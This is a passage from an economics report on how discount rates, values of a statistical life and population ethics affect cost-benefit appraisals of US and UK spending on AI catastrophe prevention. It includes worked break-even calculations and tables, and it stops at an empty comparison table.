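Freeman and Groom, writing about the environment, say that real options methods suit irreversible outcomes such as extinction or lock-in better than standard discounting does. These methods put a value on keeping a choice open until more information arrives. A measure that delays the release of a dangerous AI system might be worth paying for on these grounds, because a government can release the system later but cannot undo an extinction. This value must be calculated separately, because lowering the discount rate cannot represent it.

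### If an AI boom comes first

Powerful AI might make people much richer before it causes a disaster. If consumption per person grew by 5% a year instead of 1.5%, the first two terms of the Ramsey rule would give

δ + μg = 0.5% + 1.25 × 5% = 6.75%

At 5% growth, consumption per person would be more than four times today's level after thirty years. Even if a disaster then halved it, people would still be about twice as rich as they are now. An extra pound would do them less good than it would do an ordinary person after thirty years of 1.5% growth and no disaster. This is a strong objection to the lower rate for benefits measured in consumption, because an AI disaster may be most likely in futures where AI has made people rich.

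For deaths averted, a rising value of a statistical life offsets much of this discounting. How much depends on its income elasticity, the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 1, the value grows at 5% a year during the boom, leaving a net discount rate of 6.75% − 5% = 1.75%. The next table gives the present value of preventing a death, with today's value of a statistical life set at 100. The discount rate is δ + μg alone, compounded continuously.

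| Income elasticity | 10 years, 1.5% growth | 10 years, 5% growth | 30 years, 1.5% growth | 30 years, 5% growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 79 | 51 | 49 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 65 | 61 | 28 |
| 1 | 92 | 84 | 77 | 59 |
| 1.25 | 95 | 95 | 86 | 86 |

The boom removes almost three quarters of the value of preventing a death in thirty years if the elasticity is zero, but less than a quarter if it is 1. At 1.25, which equals μ, growth has no effect and only pure time preference is left, because the value of a life in money rises exactly as fast as the usefulness of money falls.

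An analyst has to use the same growth forecast for the discount rate and for the value of life. Freeman and Groom accept growth of about 2% a year in the value of health as a default, which suits an economy growing at about that pace. Suppose preventing a death today is worth 100. If an analyst raised the discount rate to 6.75% for an AI boom but kept the 2%, preventing a death in thirty years would be worth 24. If the value of life grows in proportion to income (an elasticity of 1), the right figure is 59.

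None of this would automatically change the official British rate. HM Treasury's headline 3% is based on a single forecast for the whole economy, and an individual department cannot substitute its own. Freeman and Groom do, however, recommend an early review if growth forecasts change substantially.

### What interest rates reveal about AI

Bond yields are a rough check on whether investors expect such a boom. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that long-term real interest rates would rise if people expected either explosive growth or extinction. People who expect to be much richer, or to die soon, have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. In their data, countries with faster expected growth tend to have higher real rates.

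The thirty-year real yield of 2.2% that Freeman and Groom recorded in June 2026 therefore suggests that investors do not generally expect 5% growth. If they were sure of it, the yield would be about 6.25% under the Ramsey rule with the deduction for rare disasters. But on the same assumptions, a one in eight chance of 5% growth for thirty years would raise the yield only from about 1.9% to 2.2%. The uncertainty in the formula is larger than that increase, so we cannot tell from the yield whether investors take such a chance seriously.

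Yields are even less informative about AI disasters, because different fears could have effects that cancel out. Fear of extinction should push yields up, but fear of a disaster that leaves people poor should push them down, because people save to protect themselves against it.

A government that checks its discount rate against the bond market could undervalue AI safety spending. If investors came to believe that AI had a 1% chance each year of ending humanity, real yields might rise by about one percentage point. A finance ministry that raised its official rate to match would then discount the benefits of AI safety spending more heavily because of the danger the spending is meant to reduce. The ministry would need to remove the part of the increase caused by that danger before using the rate to appraise a safety programme.

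### Growth and the value of survival

A boom raises the discount rate on consumption, but it can also make survival more valuable compared with further growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for much faster growth, and his answer depends heavily on μ.

If μ is 1, wellbeing rises without limit as consumption grows, so a large enough boom can justify a considerable risk of extinction. If μ is above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling. At the British value of 1.25, raising consumption without limit would add no more wellbeing each year than an extra four times today's consumption would if every added pound did as much good as an extra pound does now. At a μ of 2, the equivalent is an extra amount equal to today's consumption. People close to the ceiling would gain little from growing richer compared with what they would lose by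 dying.

Jones finds that people with a higher μ should accept much less risk, unless AI also helps them live longer. Extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does, so the prospect of better medicine can make even cautious people willing to accept more risk. An analyst appraising a safety measure that slows AI down should therefore weigh the deaths it might prevent against the deaths that faster medical progress would have prevented.

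### Using both rates in one appraisal

Often only some of an AI safety programme's benefits will resemble insurance. Freeman and Groom apply the lower rate to a project as a whole, but a department could ask HM Treasury to let it discount the insurance-like benefits separately from the rest.

Suppose a programme has expected benefits of £100 million in ten years. Of this, £40 million is consumption that survivors of a severe disaster would otherwise lose, and £60 million is the value of deaths averted. Discounting the first part at 1.5% and the second at 3% gives a present value of £79 million, compared with £74 million if the whole sum is discounted at 3% and £86 million at 1.5%. The split adds about 6% to the standard result, so overestimating the programme's effect on risk by the same proportion would cancel the gain.

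## A worked appraisal that counts only living citizens

A programme to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone breaks even when the expected present value of the lives it saves equals its cost. An analyst can calculate the risk reduction needed to break even from five numbers: the programme's cost, the number of citizens at risk, the value of a statistical life, the date of the catastrophe and the discount rate. The analyst can do this without first estimating how likely the catastrophe is.

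### The American calculation

Suppose the United States spends $10 billion now on AI safety. If the catastrophe happens, it will happen in ten years and kill all 340 million Americans. The analyst values each life at $10 million and uses a discount rate of 2%.

1. The loss in year 10 is 340 million × $10 million, or $3,400 trillion.
2. The discount factor for ten years is 0.82, so the loss has a present value of $2,789 trillion.
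3. Cutting the probability of the catastrophe by p is worth p × $2,789 trillion.
4. This equals the cost of $10 billion when p is 3.6 in a million.

In general, for a cost C, a population N, a life value V and a catastrophe T years away,

break-even risk reduction = C × (1 + r)^T / (N × V)

| Discount rate | Present value of the loss | Break-even risk reduction | As odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
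| 2% | $2,789 trillion | 3.6 in a million | 1 in 279,000 |
| 3% | $2,530 trillion | 4.0 in a million | 1 in 253,000 |
| 7% | $1,728 trillion | 5.8 in a million | 1 in 173,000 |

The programme costs each American about $29. If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting someone's risk of death by 2.9 in a million is worth $29, so a cut of that size would cover the cost if the danger were immediate. At a 7% discount rate, a benefit ten years away is worth about half as much today, so the programme would have to cut a risk that far off by about twice as much.

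The choice between a 2% and a 7% discount rate affects whether the programme's benefits exceed its cost only if the programme cuts the risk by between 3.6 and 5.8 in a million. A programme that cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000 returns 28 times its cost at 2% and 17 times at 7%.

These break-even figures are slightly too low for a count of people alive today, because some of those people will die of other causes first. Shulman and Thornley estimate that 6.45% of Americans will do so over ten years. Leaving them out raises the figures to 3.8, 4.2 and 6.2 in a million. The examples below keep the full 340 million, which in effect counts children born during the decade in place of the people who die.

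### Official American life values

The round figure of $10 million is now below the official one. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices. The department has raised the figure from $9.1 million for 2012, in line with prices and real incomes. Other agencies use similar values. For 2021, when the department's figure was $11.8 million, Shulman and Thornley report about $12.2 million at the Environmental Protection Agency and $12.1 million at the Department of Health and Human Services.

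The department also gave a range for 2021, from about $7 million to $16.5 million. The table shows the break-even risk reduction, in chances per million, at each of these values.

| Value of a statistical life | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $7 million (bottom of the 2021 range) | 5.1 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| $10 million (round figure) | 3.6 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| $14.2 million (current) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
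| $16.5 million (top of the 2021 range) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

For a catastrophe ten years away, raising the discount rate from the bottom of the range to the top changes the answer by a factor of 2.4, compared with a factor of 1.6 for raising it from 2% to 7%.

The break-even figure depends partly on how children's lives are valued, and American agencies have disagreed about that. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, set the value for people under 18 at twice the adult figure. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the commission returned to one value for all ages in February 2026. The commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had found "no sound rationale" for the doubling. About a fifth of Americans are under 18, so doubling the value of their lives would lower the break-even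 figure at 3% from 4.0 to about 3.3 in a million.

### The same calculation for Britain

British departments use a "value of a prevented fatality", which serves the same purpose as the value of a statistical life. The London Economic put it at around £1.8 million. Inflation alone will have raised that older figure since, so the results below are probably somewhat high.

This example uses a British programme that costs £1 billion, with about 69 million residents at risk and a catastrophe in year 10. The loss is 69 million × £1.8 million, or £124 trillion. The last column replaces £1.8 million with £8.59 million, the value that an academic study covered in the same article proposed.

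| Discount rate | Where it comes from | Break-even per million at £1.8 million a life | At £8.59 million a life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5% | Old health rate, and the rate proposed for social insurance | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| 3% | Headline rate since October 2026 | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| 3.5% | Headline rate before that | 11.4 | 2.4 |

A £10 billion programme would have to cut the risk by ten times as much, or 108 in a million at 3%.

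The British test is much harder to pass than the American one. If a pound is worth $1.30, a $10 billion programme costs Britain £7.7 billion. At a 3% discount rate, it would have to cut the risk by 83 in a million to pass the British test, compared with 4.0 in a million for the American one. Britain's smaller population accounts for a factor of almost five, and the lower value it places on a life accounts for a factor of just over four. The same programme could therefore pass the American test easily but fail the British one, even though it would save the same people.

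### How far away the catastrophe has to be before the rate matters

Here are the discount factors for catastrophes at four dates.

| Years away | 1.5% | 2% | 3% | 3.5% | 7% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

Each rate in the table is constant over time. The lower rates that Freeman and Groom recommend after year 30 would raise the fifty-year discount factor from 0.23 to 0.25 at the headline rate and from 0.48 to 0.52 at the social insurance rate.

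For the American programme, with its cost of $10 billion and a life value of $10 million, the break-even risk reductions per million are:

| Years away | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% | 7% figure divided by 2% figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 22 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 7.9 | 12.9 | 87 | 10.9 |

The risk reduction required at a 7% discount rate is double that required at 2% when the catastrophe is between fourteen and fifteen years away. Beyond about eighteen years, the choice between those rates affects the required reduction more than the choice between the lowest and highest American life values. When the rates are closer together, the doubling takes much longer. The reduction required at 3% is double that required at 1.5% when the catastrophe is 47 years away, and double that required at 2% when it is 71 years away.

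The largest break-even figure in the table is 87 in a million, or about 1 in 11,500. A programme that cut the risk by 1 in 10,000 would therefore pass at a 7% discount rate even with the catastrophe 50 years away, if 340 million people were still counted. But many citizens alive today will have died of other causes by then, so strictly counting only them raises the break-even figures for distant catastrophes at every discount rate.

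### Life values that rise with income

The appraisal has so far assumed that the value of a life stays the same until the catastrophe. The 2013 edition of the US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* uses an income elasticity of 1.0, so if income grows by 1.5% a year, a life valued at $10 million today would be valued at $11.6 million in ten years and $21 million in fifty.

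Allowing for rising incomes makes the programme look better. For a catastrophe in year 10, it lowers the American break-even figure from 3.6 to 3.1 in a million at a 2% discount rate, and from 5.8 to 5.0 at 7%. For a catastrophe in year 50, the figure falls from 7.9 to 3.8 at 2%, and from 87 to 41 at 7%. The choice of rate matters as much as before, because the higher life value lowers the figure by the same proportion at both rates. For the catastrophe in year 50, the figure at 7% is still eleven times the figure at 2%.

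If the value of a life grows by 2% a year, as Freeman and Groom suggest for health values, the £1 billion British programme would break even at a 3% discount rate if it cut the risk by 8.9 in a million. That is slightly less than the 9.3 in a million needed at the old health rate of 1.5% with a constant life value. Combining the old rate with a rising life value would count growing wealth twice and give 7.7 in a million, which is too favourable to the programme.

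### Counting years instead of lives

Some appraisals value the years of life a programme saves rather than the number of lives. UK government research on risks to life and health describes three measures in the Green Book: the value of a prevented fatality, the value of a statistical life-year, and the value of a quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), equal to a year in full health or a longer time in worse health.

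An analyst who counts years of life applies the discount rate twice. The analyst discounts the years someone would have lived after year 10 back to year 10, then discounts the total back to today. Forty years of life, each counted at its end, are worth 27.4 years at year 10 with a 2% rate and 13.3 with a 7% rate.

This can greatly exaggerate the effect of the discount rate. Suppose an analyst uses a 2% rate to convert the $10 million value of a life into a yearly value of about $366,000 ($10 million / 27.4), then keeps that yearly value when switching to other rates.

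| Discount rate | What 40 years are worth | Implied value of a life | Break-even per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 27.4 years | $10.0 million | 3.6 |
| 3% | 23.1 years | $8.4 million | 4.7 |
| 7% | 13.3 years | $4.9 million | 11.9 |

The required risk reduction now more than triples as the discount rate rises from 2% to 7%, whereas before it rose by 61%. People's willingness to pay for safety hasn't changed. The life has lost half its value only because the analyst calculated the yearly value at one rate and applied it at another.

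The effect disappears if the analyst recalculates the yearly value at each rate. At 7%, the yearly value becomes $10 million / 13.3, or about $750,000. Forty years are then worth $10 million again, and the programme breaks even at 5.8 in a million. Other UK government research sets out how to derive the value of a life-year from a fixed value of a prevented fatality. That method avoids the problem if the analyst uses the same rate in both steps.

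When the yearly value has an independent source, the effect of the discount rate on the value of a life does not cancel out. HM Treasury cites surveys as the basis for the British value of a QALY, £70,000. Forty years in full health are then worth £2.1 million at 1.5%, £1.6 million at 3% and £1.5 million at 3.5%. The break-even figures for the £1 billion programme become 8.0, 12.0 and 13.7 in a million. These are only slightly further apart than the figures based on £1.8 million a life, because the British rates are close together.

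The choice of official QALY value makes a much larger difference. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) notes that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service, generally uses £20,000 to £30,000. With those values, at 3%, the AI safety programme would have to cut the risk by 28 to 42 in a million instead of 12. Economists are still looking for a way to make these measures agree. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements*, a 2026 paper, proposes deriving all three from gains in life expectancy and people's own preferences about health and longevity.

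### Shulman and Thornley's package

Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to a much larger programme, a ten-year American package against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. Its parts add up to about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion:

- $176 billion for pandemic preparedness, based on doubling a five-year request in the Biden administration's 2023 budget.
- $122 billion for a network that would monitor water and sewage for new pathogens.
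- Up to $10 billion for measures against nuclear war, and less than $1 billion for the Biological Weapons Convention.
- Up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

The appraisal starts from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in a century, or 1.85% in a decade if the risk is constant. The assumed reduction from the package is 0.1 percentage points, only about a twentieth of the decade's risk.

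At the lowest official life value, $7 million, the expected American lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount at 7% for the full ten years, as if the government paid the whole cost at the start and got the whole reduction in risk at the end. This leaves $646 billion, which is well above the cost. They estimate that 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to living citizens is $517 billion. Their share of the lives saved is probably higher than 80%, since the people left out would all be young children, who have more years ahead of them than most.

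Nothing in the method depends on 7%, so other official rates can replace it.

| Discount rate | Benefit to all Americans | Benefit to Americans alive today | Return to living citizens per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5% | $1,095 billion | $876 billion | $2.20 |
| 2% | $1,042 billion | $834 billion | $2.10 |
| 3% | $945 billion | $756 billion | $1.90 |
| 3.5% | $901 billion | $721 billion | $1.80 |
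| 7% | $646 billion | $517 billion | $1.30 |

The package passes the cost-benefit test at every discount rate considered. Spreading its $400 billion cost evenly over the decade would help most at 7%, where the present value of that cost would fall to about $280 billion.

Shulman and Thornley think a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit to all Americans rises to $8.05 trillion, which is more than twenty times the cost and about twelve times their cautious estimate. The larger cut in risk contributes a factor of 5 to this increase, the higher life value a factor of 1.7 and the lower discount rate a factor of 1.5.

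Their check using life-years is less robust. At $100,000 a QALY, they value the package at $412 billion, which just exceeds the cost. But they count every remaining year of life in full at the date of the catastrophe and discount only from then to today. If they also discounted the years within each life, with forty years left on average, the value would be about $455 billion at 2%, $348 billion at 3% and $137 billion at 7%. The package would then pass at 2% but fail at 3% and 7%. This result assumes a fixed threshold of $100,000, and Shulman and Thornley argue that such thresholds have little principled basis.

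A bigger problem for AI safety is that a package can pass a cost-benefit test even if one of its parts would fail. Shulman and Thornley say the pandemic measures are worth their cost just for reducing the risk of another Covid-19. That pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. They give no separate figure for how much the AI spending reduces risk. On their cautious assumptions, $10 billion for AI breaks even at a 7% discount rate if it cuts the risk by 15 in a million, about one sixty-fifth of what they expect from the whole package. That seems a modest requirement, but the case for the whole package doesn't show that the AI spending would meet it.

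They also describe a measure that would cost $1 trillion and cut the global risk by 0.1 percentage points. It would be too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures, but worth buying for a group of countries that shared the cost. Appraisals that count only a country's own citizens are biased against measures with global benefits. An agreement to share the cost could partly correct that bias without requiring any government to count benefits to foreigners.

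### Jones's model of how much to spend

A government can use a break-even figure to judge whether a programme is worth its cost, but not to decide how large the programme should be. Jones tries to work out the right size for AI safety spending. His benchmark is Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in the face of a death risk of roughly 0.3%. He then builds a model in which society chooses what share of income to spend on safety until the danger arrives.

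The more society spends, the lower the risk, but part of the risk always remains. If s is the share of income spent each year, p the risk without any spending and φ the fraction of it that money can remove, the remaining risk is

p × (1 − φ) + p × φ × e^(−as)

where a measures how well the money works. In the main case p is 1%, φ is a half and the danger arrives in ten years. Spending the equivalent of one full year's national income would remove half of the removable risk, which makes a about 6.9. The value of life is $10 million, scaled down to $7.5 million because people will be ten years older by then. Jones discounts wellbeing at about 1% a year and uses a μ of 2. Society should keep spending until the last dollar costs it as much wellbeing as it can expect to save.

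Jones's answer, in the March 2025 version of the paper, is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving either the initial risk or the value of life reduces the answer to 8.3%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the answer falls to 5.9%, and if the initial risk is 2%, it rises to 23.2%. Across 10 million simulations with randomly drawn parameters, the average is 8.1%. Spending at least 1% is justified in 65% of the runs, but no spending is justified in a third of them, because the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk* (2025), also says that at least 1% is justified in most cases.

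These percentages are hard to reconcile with Jones's inputs. He puts consumption at $56,000 per person a year. Even if income is no higher than that, spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $88,000. In return, each person's risk of death falls by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life, before any discounting.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The formula measures spending as a share of a ten-year block of income but measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so it understates the cost of the spending by a factor of ten. The next table shows the formula's results at other official rates, first as it stands and then with both sides in annual units. The rates are only approximate substitutes, because Jones discounts wellbeing and official rates apply to money.

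| Discount rate | Best yearly spending, formula as it stands | Return on the first dollar, both sides in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (Jones's own) | 15.8% of income | 42 cents |
| 2% | 14.8% | 38 cents |
| 3% | 13.7% | 35 cents |
| 7% | 9.6% | 24 cents |

With consistent units, even the first dollar spent returns less than a dollar in the main case, and the best spending level is zero at all four rates. The simulations use the same formula, so their averages are also unreliable.

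This result depends on a guess about how well the money works, so it does not show that AI safety spending is a waste. A year's American income is about $29 trillion, so in Jones's main case $10 billion would cut the risk by about 1.2 in a million, a third of the 3.6 in a million needed to break even at 2%. Shulman and Thornley's package costs $400 billion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, an average of 25 in a million for each $10 billion. If AI spending matched that average, it would pass easily, even for a catastrophe that killed only five ninths of the population, for which the break-even figure is 6.5 in a million at 2% and 10.4 in a million at 7%.

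The two assumptions about effectiveness differ by a factor of about twenty, while raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% changes the test by a factor of 1.6. For a danger ten years away, better evidence about what safety spending achieves would help an appraiser far more than agreement on the discount rate.

### What the public institutes would have to achieve

Government spending on AI safety institutes started far below these sums. Britain announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that later became its AI Security Institute. Congress provided up to $10 million for 2024 for the Commerce Department institute that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These are starting sums, not current budgets, but the required risk reduction is proportional to spending, so it can easily be scaled to other amounts.

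The table uses official life values of £1.8 million and $14.2 million and a catastrophe in year 10 that kills everyone.

| Spending | Lower rate | Higher rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £100 million once (Britain, 1.5% and 3%) | 0.93 in a million | 1.1 in a million |
| $10 million once (United States, 2% and 7%) | 2.5 in a billion | 4.1 in a billion |

If each government spent the same sum every year for ten years, starting now, the British institute would have to cut the risk by 9.5 in a million at a 3% discount rate, and the American one by 31 in a billion at 7%.

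The institute needs to cut the risk by only a few chances in a billion, but $10 million also buys much less than $10 billion does. In Jones's main case, spending $10 million would cut the risk by only 1.2 in a billion and fail the test. At the average effectiveness of Shulman and Thornley's package, it would cut the risk by 25 in a billion and pass at either discount rate. A small institute might achieve more than expected for its budget if developers fix a dangerous system because of its tests, since the developers would pay for most of the work, but it might achieve less if they ignore its findings. The discount rate matters less than this uncertainty. Moving the American rate from 2% to 7% has the same effect on the test as raising the institute's cost from $10 million to about $16 million.

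## Counting citizens not yet born

The worked appraisal counted 340 million Americans who would be alive when the catastrophe struck. Preventing it would also allow later generations to exist, but the appraisal gave their lives no value. Whether a citizen-only appraisal should include them depends on what "citizens" means in the official rules and whether coming into existence counts as a benefit.

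### What the official texts say

OMB's 1992 A-94 refers to the citizens of the United States without saying whether they include people not yet born. Its 2003 A-4 is clearer, noting that future citizens cannot take part in choices that affect them and asking today's society to give some weight to their interests.

The British definition of social value, as value to UK residents, does not mention future residents either. But HM Treasury allows appraisals to run for up to 125 years, by which time almost everyone now living in Britain will have died. It also has extra guidance for effects more than fifty years away that involve large and irreversible transfers of wealth between generations. These rules would make little sense if only people now alive counted, so the natural reading in both countries is that future citizens or residents count too.

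This reading does not settle how to treat people whose existence depends on the decision. A new reservoir would serve the people living nearby in 2100 but barely change how many of them there are, whereas a programme that prevents extinction changes whether anyone is alive then.

### People born before the catastrophe and people born because it never happened

Suppose again that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone ten years from now. A child born in year 5 will exist whether or not the government funds the safety programme, and the programme might save her life. The value of a statistical life applies to her much as it does to anyone alive today. About 3.6 million Americans are born each year, so children born after today will make up roughly a tenth of the population by year 10.

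Someone born in year 40 will exist only if the catastrophe does not happen. The value of a statistical life does not cover her, because a person who never exists faces no risk of death. To count her, an analyst must also judge that an additional good life is a benefit in itself. Philosophers who hold the total view of population ethics accept this. Those who hold a person-affecting view think an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone who exists anyway, so they would leave her out.

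A government could avoid taking sides by asking how much its present citizens care about future generations. Shulman and Thornley suggest counting what citizens would pay, out of altruism, to benefit those generations. If each American would pay $10 a year to make humanity's survival more likely, the government could justify spending an extra $3.4 billion a year. Analysts would have to check that people had not already included this concern when valuing their own or their children's safety.

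Even ordinary policies change which individuals are born, because they affect who meets whom and when people have children. Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. Cost-benefit analysts avoid it by counting whoever is alive in a given year, so a programme's effect on who is born matters to them only if it changes the number of people.

To estimate how much it would add to count everyone born after the averted catastrophe, suppose the population stays constant, everyone lives to 80 and each year of life has the same value. The table measures all future life-years from the date of the catastrophe.

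| Discount rate | Share of the value that goes to people born later | Total benefit compared with counting only people alive at that date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 50% | 2.0 times |
| 3% | 38% | 1.6 times |
| 7% | 18% | 1.2 times |

For the $10 billion American programme, counting later generations lowers the break-even risk reduction from 3.6 to 1.8 in a million at a 2% discount rate, and from 5.8 to 4.7 in a million at 7%. Counting foreigners would have a much larger effect, multiplying the benefit by about 25. At official discount rates, future citizens strengthen the case for AI safety spending, but by much less than one might expect from the number of people who could one day live.

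### How little of the far future gets through

If a benefit is the same every year forever, the share of its present value that comes after year 100 equals the discount factor for year 100. That share is about 14% at a 2% discount rate, 5% at 3% and 0.1% at 7%. An ongoing risk of catastrophe reduces these shares further.

If the yearly benefit grows by 2% a year, the rate Freeman and Groom accept for the value of health, the share of the total that falls after year 100 rises from 5% to 38% at a discount rate of 3%, but only to 0.8% at 7%. At a discount rate of 2%, growth cancels the discounting, so every year adds the same amount and the total has no limit. The analyst can then get a finite total only by stopping the count at some date or allowing for a continuing hazard.

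Since 2018, HM Treasury has counted effects only up to year 125. Under the British discount rates in force until October 2026, this cut-off removed only 3.5% of the value of a constant yearly benefit, but about half the value of one that grew by 2% a year. The cut-off therefore hardly affects an appraisal that uses fixed money values, but it can largely determine the result of one in which the value of life rises with income.

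### Why discount rates fall with time

Both governments have used lower discount rates for distant years, mainly because nobody knows what the right rate will be. The economist Martin Weitzman set out this argument in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), reasoning that an analyst who is unsure of the rate should average the discount factors, not the rates.

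Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% for ever. Here is what a benefit of 100 is worth today.

| Years until it arrives | At 1% | At 5% | Average | Discount for waiting one more year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 91 | 61 | 76 | 2.6% |
| 50 | 61 | 8.7 | 35 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 37 | 0.8 | 19 | 1.1% |
| 200 | 14 | 0.006 | 6.8 | 1.0% |

The average of the 1% and 5% rates is 3%, at which the benefit in year 100 would be worth only 5.2 today. Its expected present value is actually 19, almost all of which comes from the possibility that the rate is 1%. By year 100, the 5% case contributes so little that the discount for one more year is close to 1%.

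Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that an analyst gets the opposite result by carrying £1 forward a hundred years instead of discounting the benefit back to today. The £1 grows to £2.70 at 1% and £131 at 5%, an average of £67. A benefit of 100 in year 100 is then worth about 1.5 today, not 19, and the implied rate rises with time. Gollier and Weitzman (2010) resolved the conflict in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?* They showed that the two methods agree once the analyst allows for how much an extra pound is worth to people at each interest rate, and that the long-run rate then falls towards its lowest possible value.

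How quickly the discount rate falls depends on how long changes in interest rates last. If high and low years soon cancel out, the average over a century is fairly predictable and the discount rate barely declines. Newell and Pizer used two centuries of American interest rates to estimate the decline in *Discounting the distant future* (2003). When they assumed that changes in interest rates were permanent, a starting discount rate of 4% fell to 2% after 100 years and 1% after 200. When they assumed that interest rates drifted back towards a long-run average, the decline was much smaller.

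Declining discount rates do not require a particular view of ethics. According to an impact case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, Freeman's team estimated a declining schedule from market interest rates, although his main co-authors usually start from fairness between generations.

### American rates for later generations

The 1992 version of Circular A-94 has no lower discount rate for benefits to later generations. An AI safety programme whose benefits arrive in a century must therefore pass a cost-benefit test at 7%, which reduces a benefit of 100 to a present value of about 0.1.

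The 2003 A-4 is slightly more generous to regulations. OMB lets agencies add a result at a lower but positive rate for rules with important effects on later generations. The document cites estimates of 1% to 3% from the 1990s and gives Weitzman's argument as one reason for a lower rate. A benefit of 100 due in a century is worth 37 today at 1% and 5 at 3%. But agencies must still report results at 3% and 7%, and OMB also gives reasons against a special rate. It says later generations will probably be richer, and that with a lower rate for distant benefits, a rule with early costs and late benefits can look better merely because the agency waits a year to evaluate it.

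The revoked 2023 revision had a full schedule, in OMB's *Circular No. A-4 Appendix* (2023). OMB treated each year's rate as the sum of two parts:

- A slow trend, whose yearly changes were permanent and had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Over a century these changes add up to a typical drift of about two points.
- A short-term cycle, whose yearly shocks were larger but faded quickly. About a sixth of a shock is left after five years.

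OMB simulated 100,000 possible paths, none of which could go below zero, and averaged the discount factors. The resulting rate was 2.0% until 2079, fell in small steps to 1.5% for 2126–2134, and reached 1.1% for 2164–2172. The decline had a modest effect. A benefit of 100 due in a century was worth 15 under the declining schedule and 14 at a constant 2%. For a benefit due in 2172, the figures were 8 and 5.

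### British rates beyond year 30

HM Treasury has used declining rates since 2003. Freeman and Groom recommended keeping them but making them decline a little less.

| Years from the start | Green Book until October 2026 | 2026 review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| After 125 | Not counted | Explicit welfare analysis |

Each rate applies only to the years in its own row. An analyst using the review's rates discounts a benefit due in year 50 at 3% for thirty years and 2.5% for twenty, so the discount factor is 1/(1.03^30 × 1.025^20), or 0.25.

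The old schedule relied on historical American interest rates. Freeman and Groom replaced these with British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 and found that the standard model no longer produced much of a decline, because British growth had been too steady. They found a larger decline only when they allowed for the possibility that growth settles at a permanently lower level. Many people they surveyed expected this, with growth falling from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. At their μ of 1.25, that alone would lower the discount rate by about 0.6 percentage points, close to the 0.75-point cut they recommended. The long-run British rate therefore depends more on judgement about future growth than on past data.

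They gave up on a fixed rate after year 125 because small errors compound. An error of a quarter of a point changes the value of a benefit due in 30 years by about 8%, and that of a benefit due in 300 years by a factor of two. An AI safety appraisal that counted every later generation would need explicit welfare analysis, which compares how well off people would be with and without the project.

The British schedule also has a weakness that the American one partly avoided. It counts years from the start of each appraisal, so the ranking of two options can reverse as time passes. Under the review's rates, a benefit of 220 in year 110 is worth more today than one of 100 in year 80. In year 80, a new appraisal would discount the remaining thirty years at 3%, making the 100 worth more. New information about growth could justify changing course, but the ranking reverses even without any. OMB's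 2023 schedule tied each rate to calendar years, so the passage of time alone would not have changed the rate for a given year.

The headline rate of 3% has applied since 28 October 2026, but it covers only the first thirty years. The rates for later years are in the discounting guidance that HM Treasury updated the same day. According to EconoTimes, the notice of that update did not describe the changes. The University of York reports that ministers accepted only some of the review's recommendations in full, so its later rates of 2.5% and 2.25% may not have become official. If HM Treasury changed only the headline rate, the schedule is now 3% until year 75 and 2.5% afterwards. A benefit of 100 due in a century would then be worth 5.9, compared with 7.8 on the review's rates.

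The next table compares the main schedules, again for a benefit of 100.

| Schedule | Due in 50 years | Due in 75 years | Due in 100 years | Due in 125 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
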